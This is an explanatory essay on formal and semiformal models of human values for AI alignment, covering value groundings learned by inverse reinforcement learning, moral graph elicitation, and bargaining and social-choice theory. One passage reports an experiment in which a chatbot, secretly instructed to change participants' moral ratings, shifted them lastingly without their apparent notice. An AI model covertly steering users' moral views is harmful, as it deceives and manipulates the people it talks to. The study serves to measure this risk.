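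The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn an individual's weights from her behaviour. The algorithm adjusts the weights until a simulated agent takes each action in each state about as often as she does. This stage assumes that she chooses according to her values, and that everyone shares the grounding from the first stage.

The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). The environment has 1,200 states, and the algorithm received 10,000 comparisons for each value. The learned groundings ranked more than 98% of new pairs of trajectories correctly, and the second stage recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

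The second simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned groundings ranked every test pair correctly, and the second stage reproduced the simulated drivers' routes, but not always their weights. For a driver with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort can look like one who also cares about the environment. The estimate still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, but it could mislead city planners who wanted to know whether drivers would accept a slower road that saves fuel.

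These tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The simulated agents maximised weighted sums, as the method assumes, and the second stage used their exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. In the road simulation, the network's three inputs were the fuel, comfort and time costs that defined the three values, so it only had to learn which input belonged to which value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a related method on real data about one-off decisions, but have not yet tested learning from real sequences of actions.

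### The same weights with a different grounding

The assumption of a shared grounding is a strong one. Suppose Ben's writing circle is choosing between two norms. Under the blunt rule, readers must mention every fault they notice. Under the gentle rule, they may mention only one. Anna and Carl both give honesty a weight of 0.4 and kindness a weight of 0.6. They agree that honesty means writers hear about the serious faults in their work. For Anna, kindness means that writers don't go home humiliated. For Carl, it means that they don't later get bad reviews for faults their friends had noticed. The circle expects the following results:

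| Share of writers or faults | Now | Blunt rule | Gentle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: serious faults the writer hears about | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Kindness (Anna): writers who go home without feeling humiliated | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Kindness (Carl): writers spared bad reviews for faults their friends noticed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The example has only one step from the present to the future, so a norm's alignment with a value is the change in the relevant share. For Anna, the blunt rule scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.04 and the gentle rule scores 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22, so she votes for the gentle rule. For Carl, the blunt rule scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 and the gentle rule scores 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so he votes for the blunt rule.

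Anna and Carl would give the same answers if asked only how important honesty and kindness are. An observer who applied Anna's grounding to everyone would conclude from Carl's vote that he gives honesty a weight above 0.64, the threshold for Anna to prefer the blunt rule, and so cares less about kindness than she does. Persuading Carl to give kindness more weight wouldn't change his vote, because on his grounding the blunt rule is better at every weight.

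### Who decides what the words mean

A common objection to these models is that the modeller chooses the list of values. If a value is missing, its influence may show up in the weights of other values, as the drivers' interest in speed did. Broad evidence supports Schwartz's list, but Osman and d'Inverno point out that new values keep emerging with new technologies. They prefer to ask the people involved, which is how fairness came up in their meetings about uHelp.

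Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, extend this to the whole design of an online system. Their example is a system that manages city traffic. Its owner, builders and users first agree on a list of value names. They then agree on what each value means in that setting, how to measure it, and which rules or incentives should promote it. Safety, for instance, might be measured by the number and severity of accidents. Finally, they assess the result. Noriega and Plaza expect that some value names will still mean different things to different groups, so they would also assess the system by each group's own measures.

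This deals well with values that a modeller has overlooked, but it does less to settle moral disagreements, because Noriega and Plaza assume that the participants can reach a consensus on these decisions. If they can't agree on the initial list, the project may end. Anna and Carl would agree on the word "kindness" in the first meeting but get stuck in the second. The doctors' ranking has the same limitation. The doctors understood justice as distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly, but two doctors who accept this definition and put justice first can still disagree about whether the last bed should go to the sickest patient or to the one who has waited longest.

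Participation also has practical limits. Osman and d'Inverno concede that the process may be too demanding for many users, and that engineers have to write the formal properties even when others have agreed on the concepts. A formula can then fail to match the agreed concept, as one does in Osman and d'Inverno's own paper. The paper describes balanced give and take as not asking for more help than one offers, but the formula divides requests by offers and treats a higher ratio as better. As printed, it gives a high fairness score to a member who asks ten times and offers once. Participants who had agreed on the words would need to check the formula to notice the mismatch.

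A defender can reply that an explicit grounding at least makes such mistakes visible. A reader can find the inverted ratio in the uHelp formula, but the same error would be much harder to find inside a network trained on general approval. Anna and Carl can also see from the writing circle's table that they disagree about what kindness is, not about how much it matters, though the table doesn't settle which of them is right.

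### Values that don't trade off

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in any other. This is reasonable for travel time and fuel, but it conflicts with Anna's refusal to sell Ben's manuscript, and many people would also reject it for a patient's consent. A weighted sum also leaves no room for incomparable values. Osman and d'Inverno allow a property to concern an action itself, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. But their scoring formula averages this property with the others, so high scores on the others can make up for a lie.

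One alternative is to combine the values non-linearly. For example, the writing circle could reject any norm that humiliates more than half of its writers. In the table, the blunt rule humiliates 80%, so the circle would reject it whatever weight honesty had. Noriega and Plaza allow for such limits with "critical states", which are conditions that must always hold or, like a complete traffic deadlock, must never occur.

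Non-linear rules for combining values are harder to learn. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a single reward function, and outside trivial cases no such function can represent a non-linear rule. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn a more flexible rule, but it would then be much harder to see what the system had learned.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues would rather explore weights that depend on context. A driver might put efficiency first in general but sustainability first in densely populated areas. In Osman and d'Inverno's model, each context similarly has its own importance for every node. Context-dependent weights can represent many apparent inconsistencies, but the number of contexts has to be limited. A model with separate weights for each of the 714 road segments could fit almost any route and would predict very little about a new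 road. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore want to state the contexts as explicit rules that people can read, and they leave open whether an algorithm could learn the boundaries between contexts from behaviour.

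## Values as criteria backed by reasons

The writing circle's table shows that Anna and Carl mean different things by kindness, but it doesn't include their reasons. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a model of values should include reasons, because people can examine and dispute them in ways they can't with a weight alone.

These researchers build on a distinction between thin and thick evaluative concepts, which Bernard Williams discussed in 1985. As Li explains, thin concepts such as "good" and "bad" evaluate something with very little description, while thick concepts such as "cruel" and "honest" describe and evaluate at once. Calling a book review "bad" expresses only disapproval, while calling it "cruel" also indicates roughly what the speaker objects to, so people can argue about whether the reviewer meant to hurt the author. A preference is thin by this standard because it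 doesn't describe the options it ranks.

### Strong evaluation

In a 1977 essay, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished two ways in which people evaluate what they want. In weak evaluation, they only consider which want is stronger, as when Anna chooses between soup and salad. In strong evaluation, they judge the wants themselves as noble or base, profound or superficial. If Anna wants to flatter Ben so that he will introduce her to his publisher, she may find this want contemptible and refuse to act on it, however strong it is.

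A weighted sum could reproduce her refusal by giving flattery a large negative weight, but it would leave out her reason, which is that she doesn't want to be a false friend. Strong evaluation also helps describe the smoker who wishes she could quit. Her craving may be as strong as ever, but she doesn't count it among her values. Taylor was describing how people understand themselves, though, and an engineer would also need a way to find out which evaluations a particular person makes.

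### Values as things to attend to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes from Taylor the idea that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In its example, someone is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend. She checks that it is open and looks for a place that allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy is a value, because she cherishes it, while the restaurant being open is just a condition for having dinner.

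To make this precise enough to record, Klingefjord and colleagues define three terms:

- An attentional policy is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice.
- An attentional policy is constitutive if it is not merely instrumental, so that the person considers attending to it part of living well.
- A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

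On this definition, the word "honesty" covers several values. One person attends to doubts about her claim and evidence against it, another to phrases her listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true as she says them. All three would call themselves honest, but they might tell Ben different things about his book.

An attentional policy resembles the groundings in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies, since both make a vague word specific. But those groundings end in properties that a computer can measure, while an attentional policy is a phrase that directs a person's attention. The theory is semiformal because it doesn't define mathematically what it means for an option to satisfy a value.

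### From interviews to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted an alignment target, which they define as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training an AI system. They rejected voting on values and averaging them. People's values depend on their circumstances and improve as they learn, and they argue that an average would discard both the context and the learning. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, has four steps:

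1. *Interview.* A participant reads a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, and says what the chatbot should consider in its answer. An interviewer based on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then asks what the participant attends to in similar choices. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so.
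2. *Value card.* The model writes a card with a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies, which the participant can edit. Software merges cards that would direct people's attention to exactly the same things.
3. *Comparison.* GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another in a particular context. Participants read three of these stories and say whether the person in each became wiser.
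4. *Graph.* If a majority say yes, an arrow goes from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.

A person considers value *A* wiser than value *B* in a context if, once she has learned to choose by *A*, she no longer needs *B* there. *A* might clarify what was important about *B*, or balance *B* with other values. For a question about a boy who won't do his homework, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and participants thought curiosity was the better route to it. They judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, since the two are important in different ways.

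Formally, a moral graph is a collection (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*) of scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges (the arrows). The elicitation process takes the scenarios and users as inputs and produces the contexts, values and edges.

To find the best value for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It gives more credit for an arrow from a highly ranked value than from an obscure one. Suppose Ben's writing circle compares four cards for the context "when a friend shows you a first draft":

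| Card | Arrows from | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Never hurt a friend | None | 0.15 |
| Say whatever you think | None | 0.15 |
| Criticise tactfully | Both cards above | 0.41 |
| Help the writer see the fault himself | Criticise tactfully | 0.49 |

In the standard formula, each card starts with 0.15 and receives 85% of the score of any card that points only to it. Tactful criticism has the most arrows, but the last card ranks highest because it receives most of tactful criticism's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

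### The abortion case

In one of their scenarios, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what she should do. One participant first answered that she should not have one, because life is sacred and abortion is murder. The researchers used a language model to rate how ideological people's first answers were, and this answer received the highest rating for the question.

The interviewer asked her about a difficult decision she had faced. She said she had once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion. She remembered being scared and not thinking through the consequences. Her faith had since matured, and she now looked to the Bible for guidance. The interviewer drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", which says the chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists things to attend to, such as situations where those beliefs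 guide a decision and feelings of loyalty in keeping to them.

She agreed with the card for Christians, but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the card was about her own conversations with the chatbot. She then accepted it "only with fellow Christians", but the printed card omits this condition. In the graph, participants judged another value in the same branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser. It directs the chatbot to consider the girl's relationship with her faith and her conscience.

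### The trial and its results

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Besides abortion and homework, the scenarios included a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

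For comparison, the researchers ran two studies with 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where participants submit statements and vote on one another's. One repeated an earlier exercise in which the AI company Anthropic collected principles for a chatbot from the public. The other used the abortion question. Participants in the moral graph study gave higher ratings on every survey question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. Of these participants, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

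This is good evidence that people like the process, but much weaker evidence for the graph, because the interview and the graph were tested together. After 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer, people might feel well represented whatever happened to their cards. A fairer test would give the comparison group the same interview and then count votes instead of building a graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix cites the same figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own, but participants could consider the position fair and still prefer their own value.

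The trial also produced evidence on three technical claims:

- *Robustness to slogans.* People whose first answers seemed ideological were as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. This shows that they were satisfied, but the researchers didn't test whether a campaign could change the graph.
- *Generalisation.* Participants chose value cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). But the software had selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, so the result says little about a card picked at random.
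- *Expertise.* "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top under PageRank as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly under a simple count of votes. This is what they hoped to see, although it is a single value on a single question.

Participants in the trial didn't use a chatbot trained on the graph, so their approval doesn't extend to how such a chatbot would behave. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they didn't ask whether people thought the right group had been consulted.

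### The case against values as text

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) expands the idea into a research programme for aligning AI systems and institutions together. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement statistic in a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. Edelman and colleagues argue that better models of value would preserve more of the original wish at each stage. The paper's favourable account of the 2024 trial is not an independent assessment, because Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord are among its main authors.

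They repeat the objection that preferences leave out reasons, and add that an interviewer can't ask about every possible pair of options. To find out whether Anna values integrity, he has to know that questions about telling the truth under pressure are relevant and questions about soup are not. He therefore needs some theory of what integrity is before he starts collecting preferences.

Their other target is what they call values-as-text, meaning principles in ordinary language without any commitment to what a value is or how values relate. These include developers' written specifications for AI systems. Anyone can read such text, and it is easy to change. But suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the chatbot should supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain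 the ideas without solving the problems. If a developer adds "be safe" after an accident, nobody can predict how the two instructions will interact in the next unusual case.

Text descriptions of values can also include things that aren't values. "Family values" may express political loyalty or be shorthand for a considered view about child welfare, and the wording is the same in both cases. Edelman and colleagues exempt legal systems from this criticism because precedents and rules of interpretation give legal texts structure.

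Value cards, like written principles, are text. A language model writes them, decides which ones to merge, and matches them to new situations. The cards narrow the range of interpretations, and the arrows let an auditor trace a winning value back to the people who supported it. But a moral graph still doesn't let anyone formally verify how a system will apply the cards, which is a complaint Edelman and colleagues make about written principles.

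### Four ways to constrain a value

Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which record what a value is about and what justifies it. They set three requirements for such models. A model should resist distortion, so that it can distinguish love or responsibility from a fad or an addiction, and a change of heart from the effects of manipulation. It should represent collective values and norms, such as trust within a community, as well as individual benefit. It should also generalise, so that the reasons behind a value can guide decisions in new situations.

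To meet these requirements, they say, a model has to restrict what counts as a value or a norm. They describe four ways of doing so:

- *By subject or format.* The definition from the moral graph study excludes merely instrumental criteria, such as acquiring wealth. Another proposal defines well-being by what people are able to do and be.
- *By connection to practice.* A rule counts as a norm only if a community practises or accepts it. Bluntness would be a norm of Ben's writing circle only if its members expected it of each other, even if the word appeared on a poster.
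- *By fitness for a function.* The philosopher David Velleman suggests that values are considerations that remain good from many standpoints. Honesty is useful to many people in many situations, while a local preference is not. Theories of fair agreement also belong here.
- *By improvement.* A new value has to correct an error in an old one or reconcile it with others. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the listener might explain when each should take priority.

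Most of this is still a plan. In a table comparing the approaches, Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. An undated project page from the Meaning Alignment Institute, where Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord work, lists training a language model on a large moral graph as in progress.

It may also be hard to tell whether a model is thick. Smart and colleagues classified only 3% of the papers in their review as thick, meaning descriptive and situated in a society, but their annotators often disagreed about this classification. Although their definition comes from anthropology and differs somewhat from the one in *Full-Stack Alignment*, anyone who wants to require thickness will need a clearer test than theirs.

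### Is the filter neutral?

Critics of preference theories say that a designer who removes objectionable preferences must rely on an outside moral standard. The same objection applies to a filter that separates values from slogans and addictions. Edelman and colleagues reply that they constrain the form of a value, not its content, much as grammar constrains sentences without determining what people say. They also argue that no method is neutral, since even choosing which preferences to ask about involves assumptions.

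The reply is strongest for addictions. In the moral graph study, participants say whether attending to something is part of living well. A smoker can leave out a craving she despises, or include tobacco if she considers it part of a good life. But the definition also lets a man include humiliating weak people if he thinks it noble, so excluding that value depends on other participants judging another one wiser.

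The form also favours some moral views over others. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate their method by turning the rule of following a religious leader's word into a value of finding people with more wisdom and life experience who can offer perspective. A believer who obeys because the leader speaks for God might not recognise this as her view. The woman in the abortion interview held that other religions are false, but her card was about helping people to follow whatever religion they have. Anna's refusal to sell Ben's manuscript at any price would also be hard to fit on a card, because a criterion such as "signs that Ben can still trust me" gives her something to look for but doesn't forbid the sale.

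Klingefjord and colleagues classify a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, which would include "slavery must end." They argue that people often adopt an ideology because of a value. For instance, someone may oppose hierarchies because he cares about hearing out people without power, and the interview can uncover that value. But two people who share it may still disagree about which laws to pass. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's announcement of the first moral graph, says that people will always disagree about exactly how models should respond but agree much more on a slightly more abstract question. Some of the agreement in the graph may therefore come from asking a more abstract question, but a chatbot still has to give the girl a particular answer.

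### The interviewer's influence

A language model asks the questions, summarises the answers and drafts the card, so the card may partly reflect the model. Many participants said they finished with a better idea of what was important to them. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview clarifies people's values, but participants could say the same if the interview had helped to form those values.

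*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the danger is real. In the experiment, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of other acts hardly changed when participants talked to a control chatbot about non-moral subjects.

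The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion. This is only indirect evidence, because a likeability score doesn't measure what a person suspected.

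The moral graph interviewer had no instructions to persuade anyone, so these results don't show that it changed people's values. The control chatbot avoided moral subjects, so its results don't show that a neutral moral interview is harmless either. A more informative study would have several models and some human interviewers question similar groups of people, and then compare the cards.

The stories in the comparison step are a clearer source of bias, because GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator is exhausted by routines until a conversation about astronomy awakens a passion. A model could just as easily write about someone with a dozen passions who achieved nothing until he learned to keep to a routine. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report showing participants the reversed story for the same pair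 of values. They acknowledge that the method is open to model bias, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

### Whether "wiser" gives a shared order

PageRank counts a chain of arrows as indirect support for the value at the end. This makes sense if the relation is transitive, as Klingefjord and colleagues assume. They say their evidence supports this assumption for at least one step.

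Even if every participant is perfectly consistent, the majority may not be. Suppose three members of the writing circle rank three cards as follows:

| Member | Wisest | Middle | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Candour | Encouragement | Patience |
| Ben | Encouragement | Patience | Candour |
| Carl | Patience | Candour | Encouragement |

Anna and Carl consider candour wiser than encouragement, Anna and Ben consider encouragement wiser than patience, and Ben and Carl consider patience wiser than candour. The arrows form a loop, and PageRank gives all three cards the same score.

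The trial produced only one small loop, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. Finding so few loops is encouraging, but the graph connects fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values, and participants never had the chance to contradict each other about most of the rest. The researchers also left out about 4% of cases, in which they found a real conflict and no value that could balance the two sides.

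A sample of Americans also can't show that people elsewhere would draw the same arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the process works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Li raises a related concern about participatory methods in general. These methods require communities to work out and communicate their values, so they may best serve communities that already have good institutions for doing this.

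Klingefjord and colleagues expect loops in the moral graph where a question is fundamentally about power and one side can gain only if the other loses. They concede that the graph offers no solution in such cases, and suggest holding a vote or giving each group its own model.

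## Values as terms of agreement among people

When one person can gain only if another loses, deciding which value is wiser may not settle what the two people should do, but they can still look for terms both would accept. Some theorists treat shared values, especially fairness, as the terms of such an agreement. They use game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

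### Two musicians and forty-three evenings

Richard Braithwaite brought game theory into moral philosophy with a lecture at Cambridge in December 1954. In the printed version, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined two neighbours who can hear each other's music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. They ask an arbitrator how to divide the evenings fairly. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). Each man's best outcome is worth 1 and his worst 0, and his preferences among gambles determine the values of the other outcomes.

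| Who plays | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

The arbitrator has to choose *x*, the share of evenings on which Luke plays alone. Matthew plays alone on the rest, so Luke's average payoff is ½ + ½*x* and Matthew's is 1 − 7*x*/9.

Braithwaite wanted the two men to benefit equally, so he needed a common unit for their payoffs. Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains how he found one. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him the most whatever his neighbour does, and a hostile strategy, which limits his neighbour to the least. Braithwaite assumed that both men gain the same amount by switching from caution to hostility while the other stays cautious. We can then calculate the division in three steps:

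1. Luke's cautious strategy is to play on a random quarter of the evenings, and his hostile strategy is to play on nine tenths of them. For Matthew, the shares are one fifth and five eighths. Switching gains Luke 221/600 on his own scale and Matthew 221/720 on his. These amounts become equal if we multiply Luke's payoffs by 5 and Matthew's by 6.
2. Suppose each man now tries to do as well as possible relative to the other. In the new units, each does better by playing, whatever his neighbour does, so both play every evening.
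3. Starting from that noise, they move to the efficient division that benefits them equally. This requires 5(½ + ½*x*) = 6(8/9 − 7*x*/9), so *x* = 17/43.

Luke therefore gets 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew gets 26. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that the neighbours would accept the common unit, because Braithwaite defended it with intricate arguments about the geometry of a parabola.

### Nash's solution and its rivals

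The mathematician John Nash had already found a solution that needs no common unit. His bargaining problem consists of the payoffs that people could reach by agreement and a nonagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. If these nonagreement payoffs are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Nash proved in 1950 that only this solution satisfies four conditions:

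- *Pareto optimality.* No other agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- *Scale invariance.* Changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

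If noise is the nonagreement point, the product is (½ + ½*x*)(8/9 − 7*x*/9), which is largest when *x* is 1/14. Luke then plays on only about 3 evenings out of 43. Doubling Matthew's payoffs would double the product for every division, so the best division would stay the same.

Other rules divide the evenings differently, although all of those below start from the same noise:

| Rule | Luke's share of the evenings |
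|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 1/14 (7%) |
| Equal gains, using the payoffs in the first table | 7/23 (30%) |
| David Gauthier: each man gets the same fraction of his largest possible gain | 4/11 (36%) |
| Braithwaite: equal gains in his common unit | 17/43 (40%) |

A person can end up worse off under Nash's rule when new options appear, even if all of them are good for him. Gauthier's rule avoids that, but if some of the parties apply it again to their combined share, they may get a different result. Rules that equalise gains avoid both problems, but their results depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is clearly best, and that choosing one commits a theorist to certain normative judgements.

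The nonagreement point also makes a large difference. If neither musician would play without an agreement, Nash's rule would give Luke 13/42 (31%) of the evenings.

### Rewarding the stronger threat

Matthew does better than Luke in every row of the second table, partly because he prefers noise to silence and Luke prefers the reverse. A breakdown in negotiations would hurt him less, so he can push for a better deal.

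In a footnote to *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) objected to Braithwaite's game-theoretic analysis of fairness, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He imagined Matthew as a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke as a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, Rawls wrote, it would then be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked. Rawls did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave. He thought a theory of fairness had to start earlier, with people committing themselves to general principles before they know which disputes the principles will settle. They would choose as carefully as if an enemy were going to assign them their places in the practice they were designing. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*,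 quotes a later passage in which Rawls also excludes political power, wealth and native endowments as the basis of political justice.

A defender of bargaining can make two replies, but neither justifies giving Matthew the larger share. The first is that power shapes many agreements that people accept, such as wage settlements. The second is that a rule has to benefit the stronger party if he is to keep to it. An equal split of the evenings meets that condition, since it gives Matthew an average payoff of 11/18, far above the 1/9 he gets when both men play at once. Any other division is also better for both men than playing at once, so mutual advantage explains why they should stop playing at the same time but not how they should divide the evenings.

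### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi took the standpoint of an impartial planner instead of a bargainer. His aggregation theorem of 1955 has three premises:

1. Each member of a group has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function *u*ᵢ represents them.
2. The planner's preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy the axioms, so a utility function *U* represents them.
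3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If at least one member prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

The conclusion is that, for some positive weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and some constant *b*,

*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*

The third premise ensures that the planner's utility depends only on the members' utilities. The first two premises imply that, for each member and for the planner, an even chance of two outcomes has a utility halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes. The planner's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because no other function of those utilities always preserves such averages.

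Utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, have often cited the theorem in their support. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents a person's preferences and need not measure her well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. A rise in well-being from 0 to 4 then adds as much utility as a rise from 4 to 16. A planner who adds up utilities will therefore favour the worse off rather than maximise total well-being. Defenders answer that we have no better measure of how much an outcome matters to someone than the risks she would take for it. Whether they are right depends on whether caution about risk is part of what people value, and decision theorists disagree about that.

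Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ben's writing circle has one ticket to a publisher's dinner, Ben and Carl want it equally, and the planner considers it equally good to give it to either. By the independence axiom, tossing a coin is as good as handing the ticket to Ben. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Carl a chance. A defender of the premise can count "Ben wins a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ben is handed the ticket". But if the planner prefers the first outcome, the third premise requires that at least one member prefer it too.

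### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. We could multiply Luke's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, and the planner's ranking would stay the same. To give people equal weight, the planner first has to put their utilities on a common scale.

In the musicians' case, the planner's choice depends on that scale. With equal weights on the payoffs in the first table, the total is 1½ − 5*x*/18, so the planner lets Matthew play every evening. If Luke's weight is more than 14/9 times Matthew's, the planner lets Luke play every evening. If it is exactly 14/9 times Matthew's, all divisions are equally good. As long as each extra evening is worth as much as the last, no choice of weights makes sharing the evenings better than giving them all to one man. The planner might recommend sharing if each man tired of hearing his neighbour night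 after night, but the payoffs would have to reflect this.

Besides Braithwaite's common unit, a simple proposal is to score everyone's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0. This gives someone choosing between two desserts the same range as someone choosing between life and death. Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in another person's position with that person's tastes, and asking which life one would prefer. People may disagree about the answer, and a planner who makes the comparison for them may mistake his own values for facts about theirs.

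### Arrow's theorem and its escapes

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns methods that use only people's rankings, with no utilities to compare. Suppose a group with a fixed, finite number of members, at least two, has to rank at least three options. Arrow proved that no method can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
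- *Collective ordering.* The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- *Pareto.* If everyone prefers *A* to *B*, the group ranks *A* above *B*.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of *A* and *B* depends only on how its members rank *A* and *B*.
- *No dictator.* There is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails to produce a collective ordering when the members' rankings combine into a loop, as Anna's, Ben's and Carl's did over candour, encouragement and patience. The Borda count avoids loops but violates independence, which is why adding comment *C* to a company's comparisons could change which of comments *A* and *B* its model ranked higher.

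Dropping any one of the conditions makes it possible to satisfy the rest. Suppose the writing circle must choose a limit of 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 words per chapter. If each member has a favourite limit and likes the others less the further they are from it, an odd number of voters can't produce a loop, and the majority will choose the median favourite. This restriction on rankings is plausible for a question about length, but less so for one that mixes length, subject and tone.

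A group can also collect its members' utilities and add them up if they are comparable, but this brings back the problem of finding a common scale. Or it can choose at random with suitable odds instead of ranking the options. Peter Fishburn studied maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons. For the loop over the three cards, the maximal lottery gives each card a one-third chance. Some people will find this fair, while others will think that a serious moral question should not depend on chance.

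### Norms that nobody negotiated

Most people follow norms they never voted on. In Cristina Bicchieri's theory, a person complies with a social norm only if she expects enough other people to follow it and thinks enough of them expect others to follow it too. So Anna might stop giving blunt comments in Ben's writing circle if she learned that the others had stopped, even if she still liked the rule.

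Brian Skyrms used simulations to study how a norm of equal division could arise without anyone designing it. Pairs of agents each claim one third, one half or two thirds of a good. They receive what they claim if the two claims add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. Strategies that do well then become more common. In 10,000 runs from random starting populations, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, 62% ended with everyone claiming half. Agents who claim half succeed with partners who claim half or one third, while agents who claim two thirds succeed only with partners who claim one third. When agents were somewhat more likely to meet others who made the same claim, all the encyclopedia's simulated populations ended with equal division.

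These results help explain why equal division is common, but not why it is fair. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that almost any norm, including a harmful one, can become stable if enough people are willing to punish violations.

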